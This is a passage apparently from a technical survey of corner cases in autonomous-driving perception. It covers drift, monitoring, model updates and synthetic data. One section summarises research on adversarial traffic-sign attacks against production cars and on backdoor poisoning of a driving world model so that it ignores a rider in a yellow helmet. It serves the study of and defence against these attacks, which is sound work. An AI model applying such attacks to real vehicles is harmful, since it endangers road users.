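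Two models may fail to detect e-scooter riders for different reasons. One went into service before e-scooters reached the city, and the other went into service afterwards but was trained on recordings from a city without them. Both models receive the same images and make the same errors. The second model's developer could have found the problem before release by testing on local recordings, while the first model's developer could find it only by watching what happened after release.

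The second model's errors do not fit neatly into the definition of a natural corner case, which refers to random events and gradual change. Nothing changed for that model after release, and e-scooters in its city were neither random nor new. But the errors are not artificial, because nobody staged the scenes or altered the data.

### What the average miss rate hides

Gradual change is easy to overlook because an overall score barely responds to it. Suppose each scene contains one road user to detect, and the model misses 40% of a new class and 2% of all others. At first the new class appears in 0.01% of scenes, and a few years later in 1%. The overall miss rates are

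$$0.0001 \times 0.40 + 0.9999 \times 0.02 \approx 2.00\%$$

$$0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 2.38\%$$

In a million scenes, the new class at first accounts for 40 of about 20,040 misses, or 0.2%, and later for 4,000 of 23,800, or 17%. Missed riders increase a hundredfold, while the overall miss rate rises by 0.38 percentage points. This is pure label shift, because the model handles each class exactly as well as before.

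A test set the developer recorded at release would still give a miss rate of 2.00%. A fresh sample of 1,000 scenes would contain about 24 misses instead of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. But about ten of those scenes would show the new class, and the model would miss about four of them. If the model's true miss rate for that class were 2%, four or more misses in ten would occur only about three times in 100,000. Ten scenes are therefore enough to reveal the problem, but only if someone has labelled the new class separately.

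### Tests on data recorded years later

A direct way to study ageing is to train models on data up to successive dates and test each one on every period. *Drift Happens* (2026) arranges the results in a "temporal drift matrix", with one row for each training cutoff and one column for each test period. Entries for periods after the cutoff show how well a model performs on data newer than its training data.

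Such tests seem to be rare for driving perception. In the closest example, *Constellation Dataset*, Turkcan, Zang and colleagues (2024) recorded a New York intersection in 2019 and 2020 and again in 2023, with a camera high on a building rather than on a vehicle. They trained one detector on each period and tested both on both periods. The scores are average precision in percent.

| Training period | Test period | Pedestrians | Vehicles | Mean |
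|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/2020 | 2019/2020 | 74.4 | 99.0 | 86.7 |
| 2019/2020 | 2023 | 77.8 | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| 2023 | 2019/2020 | 59.7 | 97.2 | 78.5 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 92.8 |

On the 2023 images, the newer model scores 7.2 points higher than the older one. Turkcan and colleagues conclude that developers should collect new data and refine their models regularly. The advice is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence that the older model had become outdated. The older model's pedestrian score was higher on the 2023 images than on images from its own period, and only its vehicle score fell.

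The two training sets also differ in how much time they cover. The older one has 6,160 frames at ten per second, or about ten minutes of video. The newer one has 4,070 frames taken 20 seconds apart, which span about 23 hours. The newer model was therefore trained on far more varied scenes, which may explain some of its lead.

Satellite images offer a longer record. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) measures how long a model stays close to the performance of a reference model. On average, a fine-tuned model remained acceptable for 5.1 years and showed clear drift after 6.4 years. Eight of the ten values in the 6.4-year average are exactly seven years, apparently the longest span the test could measure, so the true average may be higher. Both figures also depend on the chosen tolerances, and nothing suggests that streets seen from a car change at the same pace as land seen from orbit.

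A convincing driving study would record the same routes with the same sensors every year, and use equally varied training data for each period.

### Monitoring after release

ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise without any technical fault, requires developers to monitor vehicles in operation. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the purpose is to check earlier risk estimates and identify new risks as conditions change.

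One method compares recordings from different weeks. A neural network turns the recordings into lists of numbers, and a statistical test checks whether the data from two weeks could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to road tests. It found differences including more U-turns after a change of route, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road modifications that made the test cars slow down.

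Such differences can mislead developers who compare test results from different weeks. If the test cars make more U-turns in the second week, a worse score may be due to the route, not the software. The paper therefore reweights the earlier data to match the later mix. For example, if U-turns have doubled from 2% to 4% of the data, each earlier U-turn counts twice. After this correction, the estimates for two later periods were off by 0.96% and 0.50%. Reweighting cannot help with situations that are missing from the earlier data.

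Schmidt and colleagues estimate how densely the training data surround each new image in the network's internal features, for example from the distance to its nearest neighbours. A developer could average these distances over a fleet and watch for a rise.

Both methods work without labels, but this also limits them. They may flag a harmless change, such as new coat colours. If a city opens a bus lane to cars without repainting it, the images stay the same, so comparing them will not reveal the change. Developers have to learn of it from the authorities, updated maps or the behaviour of other drivers.

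### Updating the model

The usual correction is to label recordings of the new situation and train the model further. This can damage the model's earlier abilities, which is called forgetting. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, tested for forgetting in two planners, which choose the car's path from a list of detected objects. They updated each planner on seven groups of scenarios in turn and then let it drive in simulation. One method trained only small added modules called adapters. Another also replayed 512 stored samples from each group already learned. In the main run, the results on 56 test scenarios were as follows.

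| Planner | Update method | Driving score before | Driving score after | Scenarios newly failed | Scenarios newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Adapters | 0.528 | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF | Adapters with replay | 0.528 | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner | Adapters | 0.823 | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Adapters with replay | 0.823 | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |

Replay prevented most of the damage to Diffusion Planner and some of the damage to PlanTF. The order of training also mattered. Diffusion Planner finished at 0.776 even without replay when it was trained on the same groups in reverse order. None of the 24 updated planners in the core experiments drove measurably better than the version it was meant to replace.

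The choice of test can hide this. In six of the 12 PlanTF runs, the updated planner's paths were closer to the recorded human paths than before, but its driving score fell in all 12. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each update with the version in service and counting the scenarios that only the update fails.

They grouped existing logs by scenario type, not by date, and did not test perception models. The experiment therefore shows a general risk of updating models and does not measure how well developers keep up with a changing world. Still, a perception model updated only on summer recordings could plausibly get worse in snow.

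### How a new class becomes ordinary

A new class of road user stops being a corner case for a model in several steps, and e-scooters have gone through most of them. Apurv and colleagues first had to collect examples, so they drove a car with six cameras and recorded 83 encounters with riders. They used an existing detector to draw boxes around people, then tripled each box's width and extended it downwards by a quarter to include any scooter. Finally, they trained a second network to tell riders from other people.

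The test images contained 171 riders. The combined system recognised 127, mistook 13 for pedestrians and missed 31. The existing detector was responsible for all 31 misses, but it found 82% of the riders, compared with only 63% of the 985 pedestrians. In this sample, then, riders were no harder than pedestrians to detect as people, but the existing detector had no separate label for them.

Five years later, Rasch and Pai published a dataset with 5,091 labelled e-scooter riders, about 15% of all its labelled objects. They trained three standard detectors on five classes, including e-scooter riders and parked e-scooters, and the mean average precision ranged from 0.580 to 0.726. A single detector can now recognise e-scooter riders alongside pedestrians and cyclists, without a second network. The scores do not measure how well the detectors would work from a car, because Rasch and Pai recorded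 the images while walking, cycling and riding an e-scooter. They also selected images to balance the classes, so the 15% does not reflect how often e-scooter riders appear in traffic. They left out mopeds and large delivery cargo cycles because these appeared too rarely, and a detector trained only on this dataset therefore has no class for either.

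## How does deliberate manipulation produce corner cases?

An attacker can make a perception model fail by altering the digital image after the camera has recorded it, an object that the camera will record, or the data from which the model learns. Only the last method, known as data poisoning, puts a fault into the model itself, which can then fail even when nobody has altered the image or the objects in it.

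Testers and attackers use largely the same techniques. Testers want to find many different failures and repair them, while an attacker may need only one, preferably caused by a change that passers-by will not notice. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a test platform with 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, which can also pass control commands from its simulator to physical vehicles. Houben and colleagues describe DeepXplore, a test method that works without labels. Three networks classify the same image, and software alters the image until their answers differ. At least one network must then be wrong, so the altered image counts as a corner case.

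### Adversarial examples

Suppose a model h correctly assigns the label y to an image x. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

$$h(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here δ is the change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is a limit that the researcher sets. Some researchers limit the largest change to any single pixel, while others limit the number of pixels that change, in extreme cases to one. The limit is meant to preserve the true label. A stop sign with slightly different pixel values is still a stop sign, but unlimited changes could turn the image into one of a different sign.

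A camera image has so many pixels that tiny changes can add up. Suppose a model computes its score for "stop sign" by adding the contributions of a million pixels, and one step of brightness in any pixel moves the score by 0.00001. If every pixel changes by two steps in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000,000 × 2 × 0.00001 = 20. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by only about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but the example shows how a model can cope with random noise and still fail on a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

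How large a shift the model can tolerate depends on how close the image lies to the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another. *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this closeness to look for corner cases. One version of its measure compares the network's internal responses to different samples. It divides a sample's distance from the nearest training sample of the same class by its distance from the nearest sample of any other class. A stop sign at distance 3 from the nearest stop sign and 2 from the nearest speed-limit sign scores 1.5, which is suspicious. The paper tests the method on handwritten digits and industrial data, not on driving scenes. It scores the method only on samples the model had already misclassified, so the tests do not show how well it finds correct answers that a small change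 would overturn.

Another explanation is that attacks exploit real patterns the model has learned from its data. Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people perceive it. If a faint texture accompanies stop signs in the training data, the model may come to depend on it, and altering the texture can change the model's prediction while the sign looks the same to a driver.

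In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated images meant to make models report a stop sign, leaving out one feature of a real sign at a time. Models reported a stop sign in 82% of cases without the text, 69% without the colour and 62% without the shape. With shape, colour, text and pattern all left out, they still did so in 54% of cases, although few people saw a stop sign. Shape and colour are visible, so the first three figures mainly suggest that models give visible features different weights than people do. The 54% fits better with the idea that models respond to features people overlook. However, each variant had only three generated images, all from a process designed to mislead a detector.

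### From altered images to production cars

Early experiments with traffic signs often took place on a computer. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes a test on 1,000 images from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Signs altered with the paper's new method misled the model in 99.07% of cases, compared with 96.38% for an established method. After random image transformations, 3.6% of the new adversarial examples stopped working, compared with 89.75% of the older kind. About 955 of the 1,000 images would therefore still mislead the model with the new method, and about 99 with the older one. This matters on the road because distance, angle and light change as the car approaches a sign.

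*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently mislead a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The researchers claimed this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that, overall, published attacks succeeded much less often than expected when tested on commercial systems. Some attacks worked very reliably against certain functions of these systems, but this success did not carry over to others.

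One likely reason is that commercial systems store the signs they have recognised. Suppose a car keeps displaying a stop sign after recognising it in a single frame, and an attack hides the sign in 95% of frames. If the camera takes 20 frames during the approach and the frames are independent, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The same memory could help an attack that makes a false sign appear. An image that fools the system in only 5% of frames would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 frames. Successive frames are not independent, and a system may require several matching frames, but a success rate per image can still overstate how well an attack hides a sign and understate how well it creates a false one.

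Ma and colleagues tested false signs whose patterns resembled advertising logos or graffiti. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the signs on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario, while an experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. Between passes, the team drove away and made sure the system had cleared its memory. Across all scenarios, the display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of passes.

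This result is compatible with the earlier failures because Ma and colleagues used a new method, tested only two cars, and did not try to hide a genuine sign. They also recorded what the car displayed, not whether it braked. They tested braking in a simulator, where the car stopped for the false sign in all ten runs but never for three older patterns. In a physical comparison, one of the older patterns worked only from about 15 m and the new one from as far as 30 m, which gives the car more time to react.

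Attackers usually do not know which model a production car uses, so they must develop the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Houben and colleagues report good transfer for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead a model on many images. By contrast, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested seven segmentation models and found that a patch made for one might not affect another at all, although patches still worked in new cities and under new lighting and angles. In digital tests by Ma and colleagues, one older pattern succeeded in 98.6% of cases against the model it was built for but in less than 5% against most others, while their own method averaged 82.7% across eight models. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on the method, so the failure of one attack is little evidence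 that another will fail.

Defences against such patterns also have drawbacks. Ma and colleagues tried a filter that reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but with this filter the model detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another filter preserved 97% of genuine detections but left the attack's success rate at 83%.

### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

A perception error becomes dangerous only if it changes what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites two earlier experiments with opposite outcomes. In one, Sato and colleagues used patches on the road surface to make automated lane-centring systems steer out of the lane before a driver could have reacted. In the other, an attack made a perception component miss its target more than 70% of the time, but this had no effect on the complete system, which also tracked objects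 over time and planned the car's path.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examined several complete driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. Even when an attack consistently produced wrong steering predictions, other modules could prevent the car from following them. Attacks that made a car stop often worked on several systems, while attacks with other aims needed more tailoring. This may be because many kinds of false detection can make a car brake, whereas steering it to a chosen place requires a specific sequence of errors.

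Tests also need runs without an attack. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found OpenPilot, which controls speed and steering, highly vulnerable to patches in simulation. But OpenPilot also behaved unsafely without them, for example by braking hard only when very close to the vehicle ahead. A tester who ran only attacks might blame the patch for all the late braking.

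### Signs that look weathered

Sunlight, rain and dirt damage road signs, and a badly faded sign can become a natural corner case. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) imitated such damage on purpose. They trained an image generator on 4,529 photographs of signs, about half of them damaged, and used it to find damage that misled a classifier. On one dataset, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% on ordinary signs to 4.6% on altered ones.

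Real damage was far less harmful. In a separate test, a baseline classifier still recognised 90.1% of naturally damaged signs. The two tests used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that searching for the model's weak points caused most of the harm, much as chosen pixel changes add up while random ones cancel out. Real weathering is not tailored to a classifier, so it would produce one of these patterns only by chance, although Irshad and colleagues describe their perturbations as emerging passively over time.

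They also printed clean and altered versions of a 50 speed-limit sign and photographed them indoors and outdoors with a phone. The altered signs misled the classifier from various distances and angles, but the results are examples without a success rate.

Training on the altered images also helped a classifier recognise naturally damaged signs. Its accuracy on these signs was 95.4%, compared with 93.4% after training with generic disturbances such as blur and fog. However, training on altered images raised accuracy against new attacks of the same kind only to 50.7% on the first dataset, so a model that handles natural damage better can still be vulnerable to an attacker.

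### Poisoned training data

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists several ways to poison the data for a vehicle's vision system, including adding or deleting samples, falsifying labels and interfering with the data during collection. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general from a backdoor, which makes it fail only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Ordinary tests can reveal a general decline but will usually miss a backdoor, because the test data do not contain the trigger.

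*BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop. Another module uses this prediction to plan the car's path. The researchers poisoned 2.5% or 5% of the data used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) so that the model would omit a delivery rider in a yellow helmet from its prediction. The trigger worked in the world model in 92.5% of cases and affected the planned path in 86.2%. On clean data, the poisoned model's error was comparable to that of an unpoisoned model.

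The backdoor was fairly specific, but not completely. Measured by the planned path, a rider in blue clothing activated it in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Unless a clean model makes the same errors about as often, the poisoning also endangered road users the attacker had not targeted.

Triggers can look ordinary. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) criticises earlier triggers as conspicuous, uses a generative model to make ones that blend into the road scene, and reports a high success rate.

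A backdoor can look like an ordinary gap in the training data. A system tested by Koopman's team had trouble with yellow clothing, apparently because of such a gap. If a car ignores a rider in a yellow helmet, a developer cannot tell from that failure alone whether the training data lacked such riders or someone had tampered with it.

Common countermeasures include checking training data, flagging unusual samples and using training methods that are less sensitive to poisoned samples. Flagging unusual samples also catches natural corner cases, such as the bear in the street. Automatically discarding flagged samples would remove some of the most valuable recordings, so a person has to review them.

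Researchers created the poisoned datasets and altered signs in all these experiments, so the experiments show that such attacks are possible but not whether anyone has used one on a production vehicle. A lack of reported backdoors would be weak evidence that none exist, because attackers design them to leave ordinary test results unchanged. People do deface signs and put joke stickers on them, but they can do this without knowing anything about a model, and a resulting error would not show that anyone had intended it.

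### Do manipulated inputs count as corner cases?

Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick introduce adversarial examples as a type of corner case, because a small change to the input can alter the result. They later allow that an attack may fall outside the classic notion of a corner case because the manipulation is targeted. Houben and colleagues count any input that causes incorrect behaviour as a corner case, whether or not it has been altered. But they add that robustness to adversarial examples may be more a matter of security than of safety, whereas robustness to weather and noise is highly relevant to safety.

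Ouyang and colleagues build sensitivity to small changes into the definition itself. In the notation used above, their set of corner cases is

$$\{\,x \mid h(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } 0 < \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Under this definition, the corner case is x, the image before the change. An unaltered photograph of a clean stop sign qualifies if a small manipulation would make the model misread it, even if nobody ever makes that change. The number of images that qualify depends heavily on ε. *Rogue Signs* reports an attack that worked on 99.07% of the test images, so if ε allowed changes of that size, nearly every ordinary sign would be a corner case. With a much smaller ε, only images close to the decision boundary would qualify. The definition is useful for measuring how fragile a model is, but it does not separate unusual situations from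 ordinary ones.

The weighted loss of Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick has the opposite problem. An adversarial stop sign still has a clear true label, so the best possible predictor would have almost no expected loss on it, and a strict reading of the definition excludes the image. Using the model's own probabilities instead does not help if the model is confidently wrong. The formula can therefore miss an adversarial example on either reading, although they call it a corner case in their introduction.

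If corner cases are defined by a model's expected performance on a relevant driving task, a manipulated sign that reliably misleads the model is a corner case, whatever the intention behind it. The argument for excluding such signs is strongest when developers count corner cases, because software can generate thousands of slightly different adversarial signs from one weakness. A test set that counts each of them separately would look much more varied than it is, and might still contain no flooded road or fallen tree.

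## How are corner cases synthesised?

Developers synthesise corner cases by computing some or all of the sensor data. This lets them obtain scenes that altering signs and pixels does not produce, such as a flooded street or a fallen tree, without waiting for them to occur. Some methods add fog to a photograph and leave every object in place, while others generate an entire drive.

| Method | What comes from a recording | Who chooses the rare event | Where the labels come from |
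|---|---|---|---|
| Weather added to a photograph | The scene and all its objects | The developer, who sets the type and strength of the weather | The original photograph's labels |
| Object pasted into a photograph | Everything except the object | The developer, or software that picks an object and a place | The original labels plus the object's outline |
| Reconstruction of a recorded scene | The look of the street and most of the movement | The developer, sometimes with a language model | Object positions in the edited scene |
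| Game engine | Usually nothing | The author of a script, or a person driving in the simulator | The simulator's list of objects |
| Generative model | Sometimes a starting image or video | The developer, through a text prompt or a layout | The layout, or people who label the result |

How much of a sample stays natural depends on whether one counts pixels or objects. Adding fog changes almost every pixel of a photograph but none of its objects. A pasted animal 30 pixels high and 40 pixels wide changes only 0.06% of a two-megapixel image, but that may be the part that matters most for driving. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) call photographs with added fog "partially synthetic", and the term fits photographs with pasted objects equally well.

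None of these methods measures how often an event happens on the road. The developer decides how many foggy streets or stray animals to generate, which sets their frequency in the dataset.

### Weather over a photograph

Fog is the simplest case because a short formula describes its main effect. It weakens the light from each object and adds scattered light of its own:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + L\,(1-t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta\,\ell(x)}$$

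R(x) is pixel x in the clear photograph, I(x) is the same pixel in fog, L is the scattered light, ℓ(x) is the distance to the object, and β sets the thickness of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, or about 3/β. With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is 150 m, and 37% of the light from a pedestrian 50 m away reaches the camera. If the densities in Schmidt and colleagues' fog experiment are values of β, they correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m.

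The difficult part is estimating the distance, which the software needs for every pixel. Cityscapes includes a second image from a neighbouring camera, and an algorithm can estimate distances by comparing the two. However, these estimates contain large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each photograph into about 2,000 patches. They fitted a flat surface to each patch that had enough reliable distances, and gave every other patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour.

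Any remaining distance errors are visible in the image. Suppose a pole stands 20 m away, but the software assigns it the distance of the wall behind it, 60 m. With β = 0.02, 30% of the pole's light reaches the camera instead of 67%, so the pole fades into the fog while the kerb beside it stays clear. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids this by adding fog to 25,000 rendered images, for which the distances are exact. It describes the result as far more realistic than the foggy Cityscapes images. This may well be true of the fog, but the street scenes are now artificial too.

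The formula also assumes evenly spread fog and constant daylight, so it produces no fog banks and no glow around headlights. Reusing the labels from the clear photograph saves a great deal of work, but those labels also mark objects that the fog has almost hidden. Training then penalises the model for missing a pedestrian whom a person could not see in the image either.

Rain requires more steps. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) first add a haze to represent the many drops too small or too distant to see individually. In a simulated rainfall of 50 mm per hour, only 1.24% of drops covered more than a pixel. A physics program then computes the paths of the larger drops. For each visible drop, the software picks a matching streak from a database, bends it to fit the path, and adjusts its brightness to the surrounding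 light. A raindrop gathers light from a much wider angle than the camera does, so the software has to estimate what lies beyond the edges of the photograph.

Drawing computed rain onto photographs lets developers set the rainfall from 5 to more than 200 mm per hour, whereas most recordings are labelled only as rainy or dry. But the road still looks dry and the sky bright. Tremblay and colleagues therefore also tried passing the photograph through a generative adversarial network before drawing the rain. This kind of network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and here it made the scene look wet and gloomy.

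*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) computes how a road would look when wet. Existing models estimate distances and find the road and pavement. The software then adds reflections, puddles, fog and rain streaks, in that order. To make reflections, it flips the upper part of the picture downwards about the highest line that contains ground, and blurs the result. The puddles get their shapes from a random pattern that graphics programmers use for terrain and water.

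Both shortcuts can cause errors. A mirror line is correct only for objects that stand on it, and the reflection of a nearby car should begin lower, at its tyres. The random pattern puts puddles anywhere on the ground, but real water collects in dips and along kerbs. The method also leaves out raindrops on the lens, which are common in recordings from cars. The wet road still appears to matter, since reflections lowered the scores of two segmentation models more than puddles did when Tijink and colleagues added the effects one at a time. Methods that draw only streaks therefore probably leave out much of what makes rain difficult.

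Cruder tools do not use distances. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) imitates snow by overexposing the bright parts of an image, adding a texture of flakes and putting fog over the top half to change the sky. The overexposure whitens whatever was already bright, such as a white van, and may leave dark roofs without snow.

Developers can also give the photograph to a general image-editing model with an instruction such as "add heavy rain". *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models with two rule-based tools on 40 photographs. Three other AI models judged whether the weather looked convincing and whether the rest of the scene was unchanged. They accepted 94.8% of the edits by the best generative model, Qwen, and 26.3% of those by the best rule-based tool, imgaug.

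The reasons for rejection matter more for the labels. With imgaug, 97.5% of rejections were solely because the weather looked artificial. Changes to the scene were the sole reason for 66.7% of rejections with Qwen and 74.0% with OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, or about 3% and 10% of all verdicts on their edits. If an edit removes a cyclist or shifts a parked car, the old labels are wrong, so someone has to check for such changes. Computed fog may look poor, but it does not move objects, so the existing bounding boxes stay correct.

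### Objects pasted into a photograph

To add an animal to a recorded road scene, a developer needs a cut-out photograph or 3D model of the animal and a place where it could stand. The software scales the animal, hides any part that lies behind other objects, adjusts its colour to the light, and ideally adds a shadow. The animal's outline provides the new label. The same procedure works with ordinary objects, and Sakaridis and colleagues mention earlier work that added virtual cars to real urban scenes.

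An inserted object's size has to match its position in the image. On a flat road, with a level camera, the object's height in the image divided by the distance from its feet to the horizon equals its true height divided by the camera's height above the road. If the camera is 1.5 m up, a dog 0.6 m tall must reach 40% of the way from its feet to the horizon, however far away it is. A dog that reaches 80% of the way is either 1.2 m tall or floating above the road.

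Even when an animal is pasted into a photograph at the right size, its edge may be too sharp, its shadow may be missing or fall the wrong way, and its grain may differ from the rest of the photograph. A model trained on many such images could learn to detect the edges instead of the animals.

A pasted object can also contradict the other sensors. If the developer adds an animal to the camera image but leaves the lidar data unchanged, the lidar data still show an empty road, with laser points on the asphalt behind the animal. A system that combines both sensors then receives conflicting data that a real animal would hardly ever produce. Fog added only to the camera image causes the same problem, since it can hide a car that the lidar data still show clearly.

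A single edited photograph also doesn't show how anything moves. *ExceptionDrive* inserts hazards into nuScenes scenes but leaves the other traffic unchanged. The drivers in the original recording had no collapsed road to avoid, so an edited image may show a car driving normally towards a hole that its driver would have seen.

### Rebuilding a recorded scene

Developers can change how a recorded event unfolds by turning the recording into a 3D scene, moving a vehicle and rendering new images. *CARLA-GS* (Huang, Ma and Ke, 2026) does this with 3D Gaussians, which are soft, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Software places many of these blobs in the scene and adjusts their position, shape, colour and opacity until the rendered images match the recorded frames. It stores each vehicle separately from the background, so a developer can move one car without changing the street.

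A recording from a few cameras on one car shows most surfaces from only a few angles, and the surfaces rebuilt from it tend to be bumpy. Huang and colleagues therefore added training penalties that favour flat, smooth surfaces. One measure of error in surface direction fell from 0.682 to 0.350, while image quality dropped slightly.

A large language model then plans the new event in two steps. It first receives the recent positions, speeds and directions of all vehicles, together with a dangerous behaviour such as sudden braking, cutting in or drifting out of lane. It selects a vehicle to carry out this behaviour and one of four zones around the recording car (front, back, left or right) where there should be a risk of collision. In the second step, it writes a list of times and positions that leads the selected vehicle to a point in that zone.

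Such a list might require a car to turn faster than any car can. The researchers therefore pass it to CARLA, the driving simulator used in the attack tests described earlier. There, a controller steers, accelerates and brakes a simulated car to follow the planned path as closely as its motion allows. The resulting positions go back into the 3D scene, and the renderer produces the video. If the original vehicle looks torn from the new angle, a model generated from close-up frames can replace it.

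The researchers made 85 scenarios from eight sequences of the Waymo Open Dataset and compared the language model with two simpler ways of choosing a path.

| How the path was chosen | Reached the intended zone | Came within one second of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.3% | 73.8% |
| By fixed rules | 13.8% | 61.3% |
| By the language model | 43.8% | 92.5% |

The 92.5% is less impressive given that random paths were already dangerous in almost three quarters of cases. The language model's clearest advantage was control, but it still reached the intended zone less than half the time. The researchers inspected its outputs by hand and judged only 29.4% to be valid. A developer who wants a specific event therefore has to generate several candidates and check them.

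CARLA made the motion smoother. The 95th percentile of a path's sideways acceleration fell on average from 2.66 to 2.02 m/s², although the share of uncomfortable moments barely changed. Rebuilding a scene with 100 frames from three cameras took about two hours on one graphics card, but each further event in it took only about two minutes to plan and simulate.

In this method, the vehicles' behaviour is probably less realistic than their appearance. The language model has to end the path at a collision point, whereas a person who brakes suddenly usually has a reason, such as a ball on the road. Only the chosen vehicle gets a new path, so the other drivers carry on as they did in the recording, and a car behind one that brakes might drive into it. The lighting can also be wrong, since a moved car may leave its old shadow on the road. Huang and colleagues leave testing the videos in training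 or evaluation to future work.

### Driving in a game engine

In a full simulation, developers build everything in the scene from 3D models. CARLA runs on the Unreal game engine and simulates streets, weather, vehicles and pedestrians. A separate program sends it commands and receives sensor data from it. *CornerSim* (Daoud, Bunel and Guériau, 2024) uses this setup to create corner cases at the levels of the taxonomy described earlier.

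Each case starts with a script, a text file whose contents depend on the case's level. For a package on the street, the script needs a location and a description of the object. For a child running into the road, it also needs a timeline with the child's starting time and speed. For dirt on the windscreen, it describes the sensor and the distribution of the dirt. CARLA runs the script and advances the simulation in steps, so that all the sensor data in a sample come from the same instant.

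A simulated camera renders the scene from the car's position. A simulated lidar traces laser beams through the scene and computes where they hit a surface. How well these simulations reproduce corner cases depends on how much of the sensor's physics the developers include. For example, black cars can disappear from natural lidar data because dark paint returns little light. This corner case will never occur in a simulation that returns a distance regardless of the paint. *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion* (Kowol, 2023) uses natural recordings for radar because accurate radar data are difficult to synthesise.

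The labels take almost no work to produce, since the simulator stores the position and class of every object. Daoud and colleagues project these positions into the camera image, remove objects that are not visible, and compute a bounding box for each remaining object. Labelling their 2,000 images by hand would take a long time, since they report an average of 150 objects per image.

Such labels are exact, but they can follow different conventions from labels drawn by hand. The synthetic images contain 41 labelled buildings each on average, compared with 2.6 in Cityscapes. The researchers suggest this is because people draw one outline around a whole row of houses, while the simulator lists each house separately. The smallest object in every synthetic class covers exactly 16 pixels, which looks like a cut-off in the software. In Cityscapes, the smallest sizes range from 5 to 132 pixels, depending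 on the class.

The dataset also shows how arbitrary object frequencies can be. It contains 6,876 riders and 5,383 cars, whereas Cityscapes has 2,485 riders and 17,212 cars. More riders may be useful for training, but these counts are not a sound basis for estimating how often a car meets a cyclist.

According to Kowol, the two main weaknesses of simulated data are that the world looks unreal and road users move unnaturally. A scripted pedestrian can step out at the worst moment, but she may walk at a constant speed and never look at the approaching car. Kowol had people drive in the CARLA simulator, on a test rig called A-Eye, to find critical situations, so the corner cases did not have to be scripted in advance. This made the drivers' behaviour human, but all other road users were still simulated.

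### Generated images and driving world models

A 3D artist needs some time to build a convincing elephant for a game engine, while a generative model may need only a sentence. Many image generators use diffusion. During training, software adds noise to images, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. Developers can guide generation with text or a layout, such as a road map and boxes marking where each vehicle and pedestrian should be.

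The layout also provides the labels, but these are correct only if the image follows the layout. The network might draw a bollard in a box labelled "pedestrian", or add a second pedestrian without a box. One could run a detector over the images and discard those where it disagrees with the layout, but this also removes correctly drawn pedestrians that the detector misses, which are the corner cases the developer was looking for. Some selection is still common. Tijink and colleagues mention a generative weather method that keeps only the 4% of images with the highest automatic score for matching the prompt.

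*RealWeather* (2026) warns that guiding a model only by a scene's structure may preserve the shapes of puddles or piled-up snow when the model is supposed to show clear weather. Its method learns from videos of real bad weather and can produce effects such as spray from tyres, which a programmer would otherwise have to simulate.

A driving world model generates a sequence in which each new frame depends on what the car does. This matters for testing because the other vehicles in a replayed recording move as they did originally, even if the tested car brakes or swerves. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares testing with a recording to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Waymo also uses an AI system called the Critic to find undesirable driving in millions of road miles a week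 and tens of billions of simulated miles.

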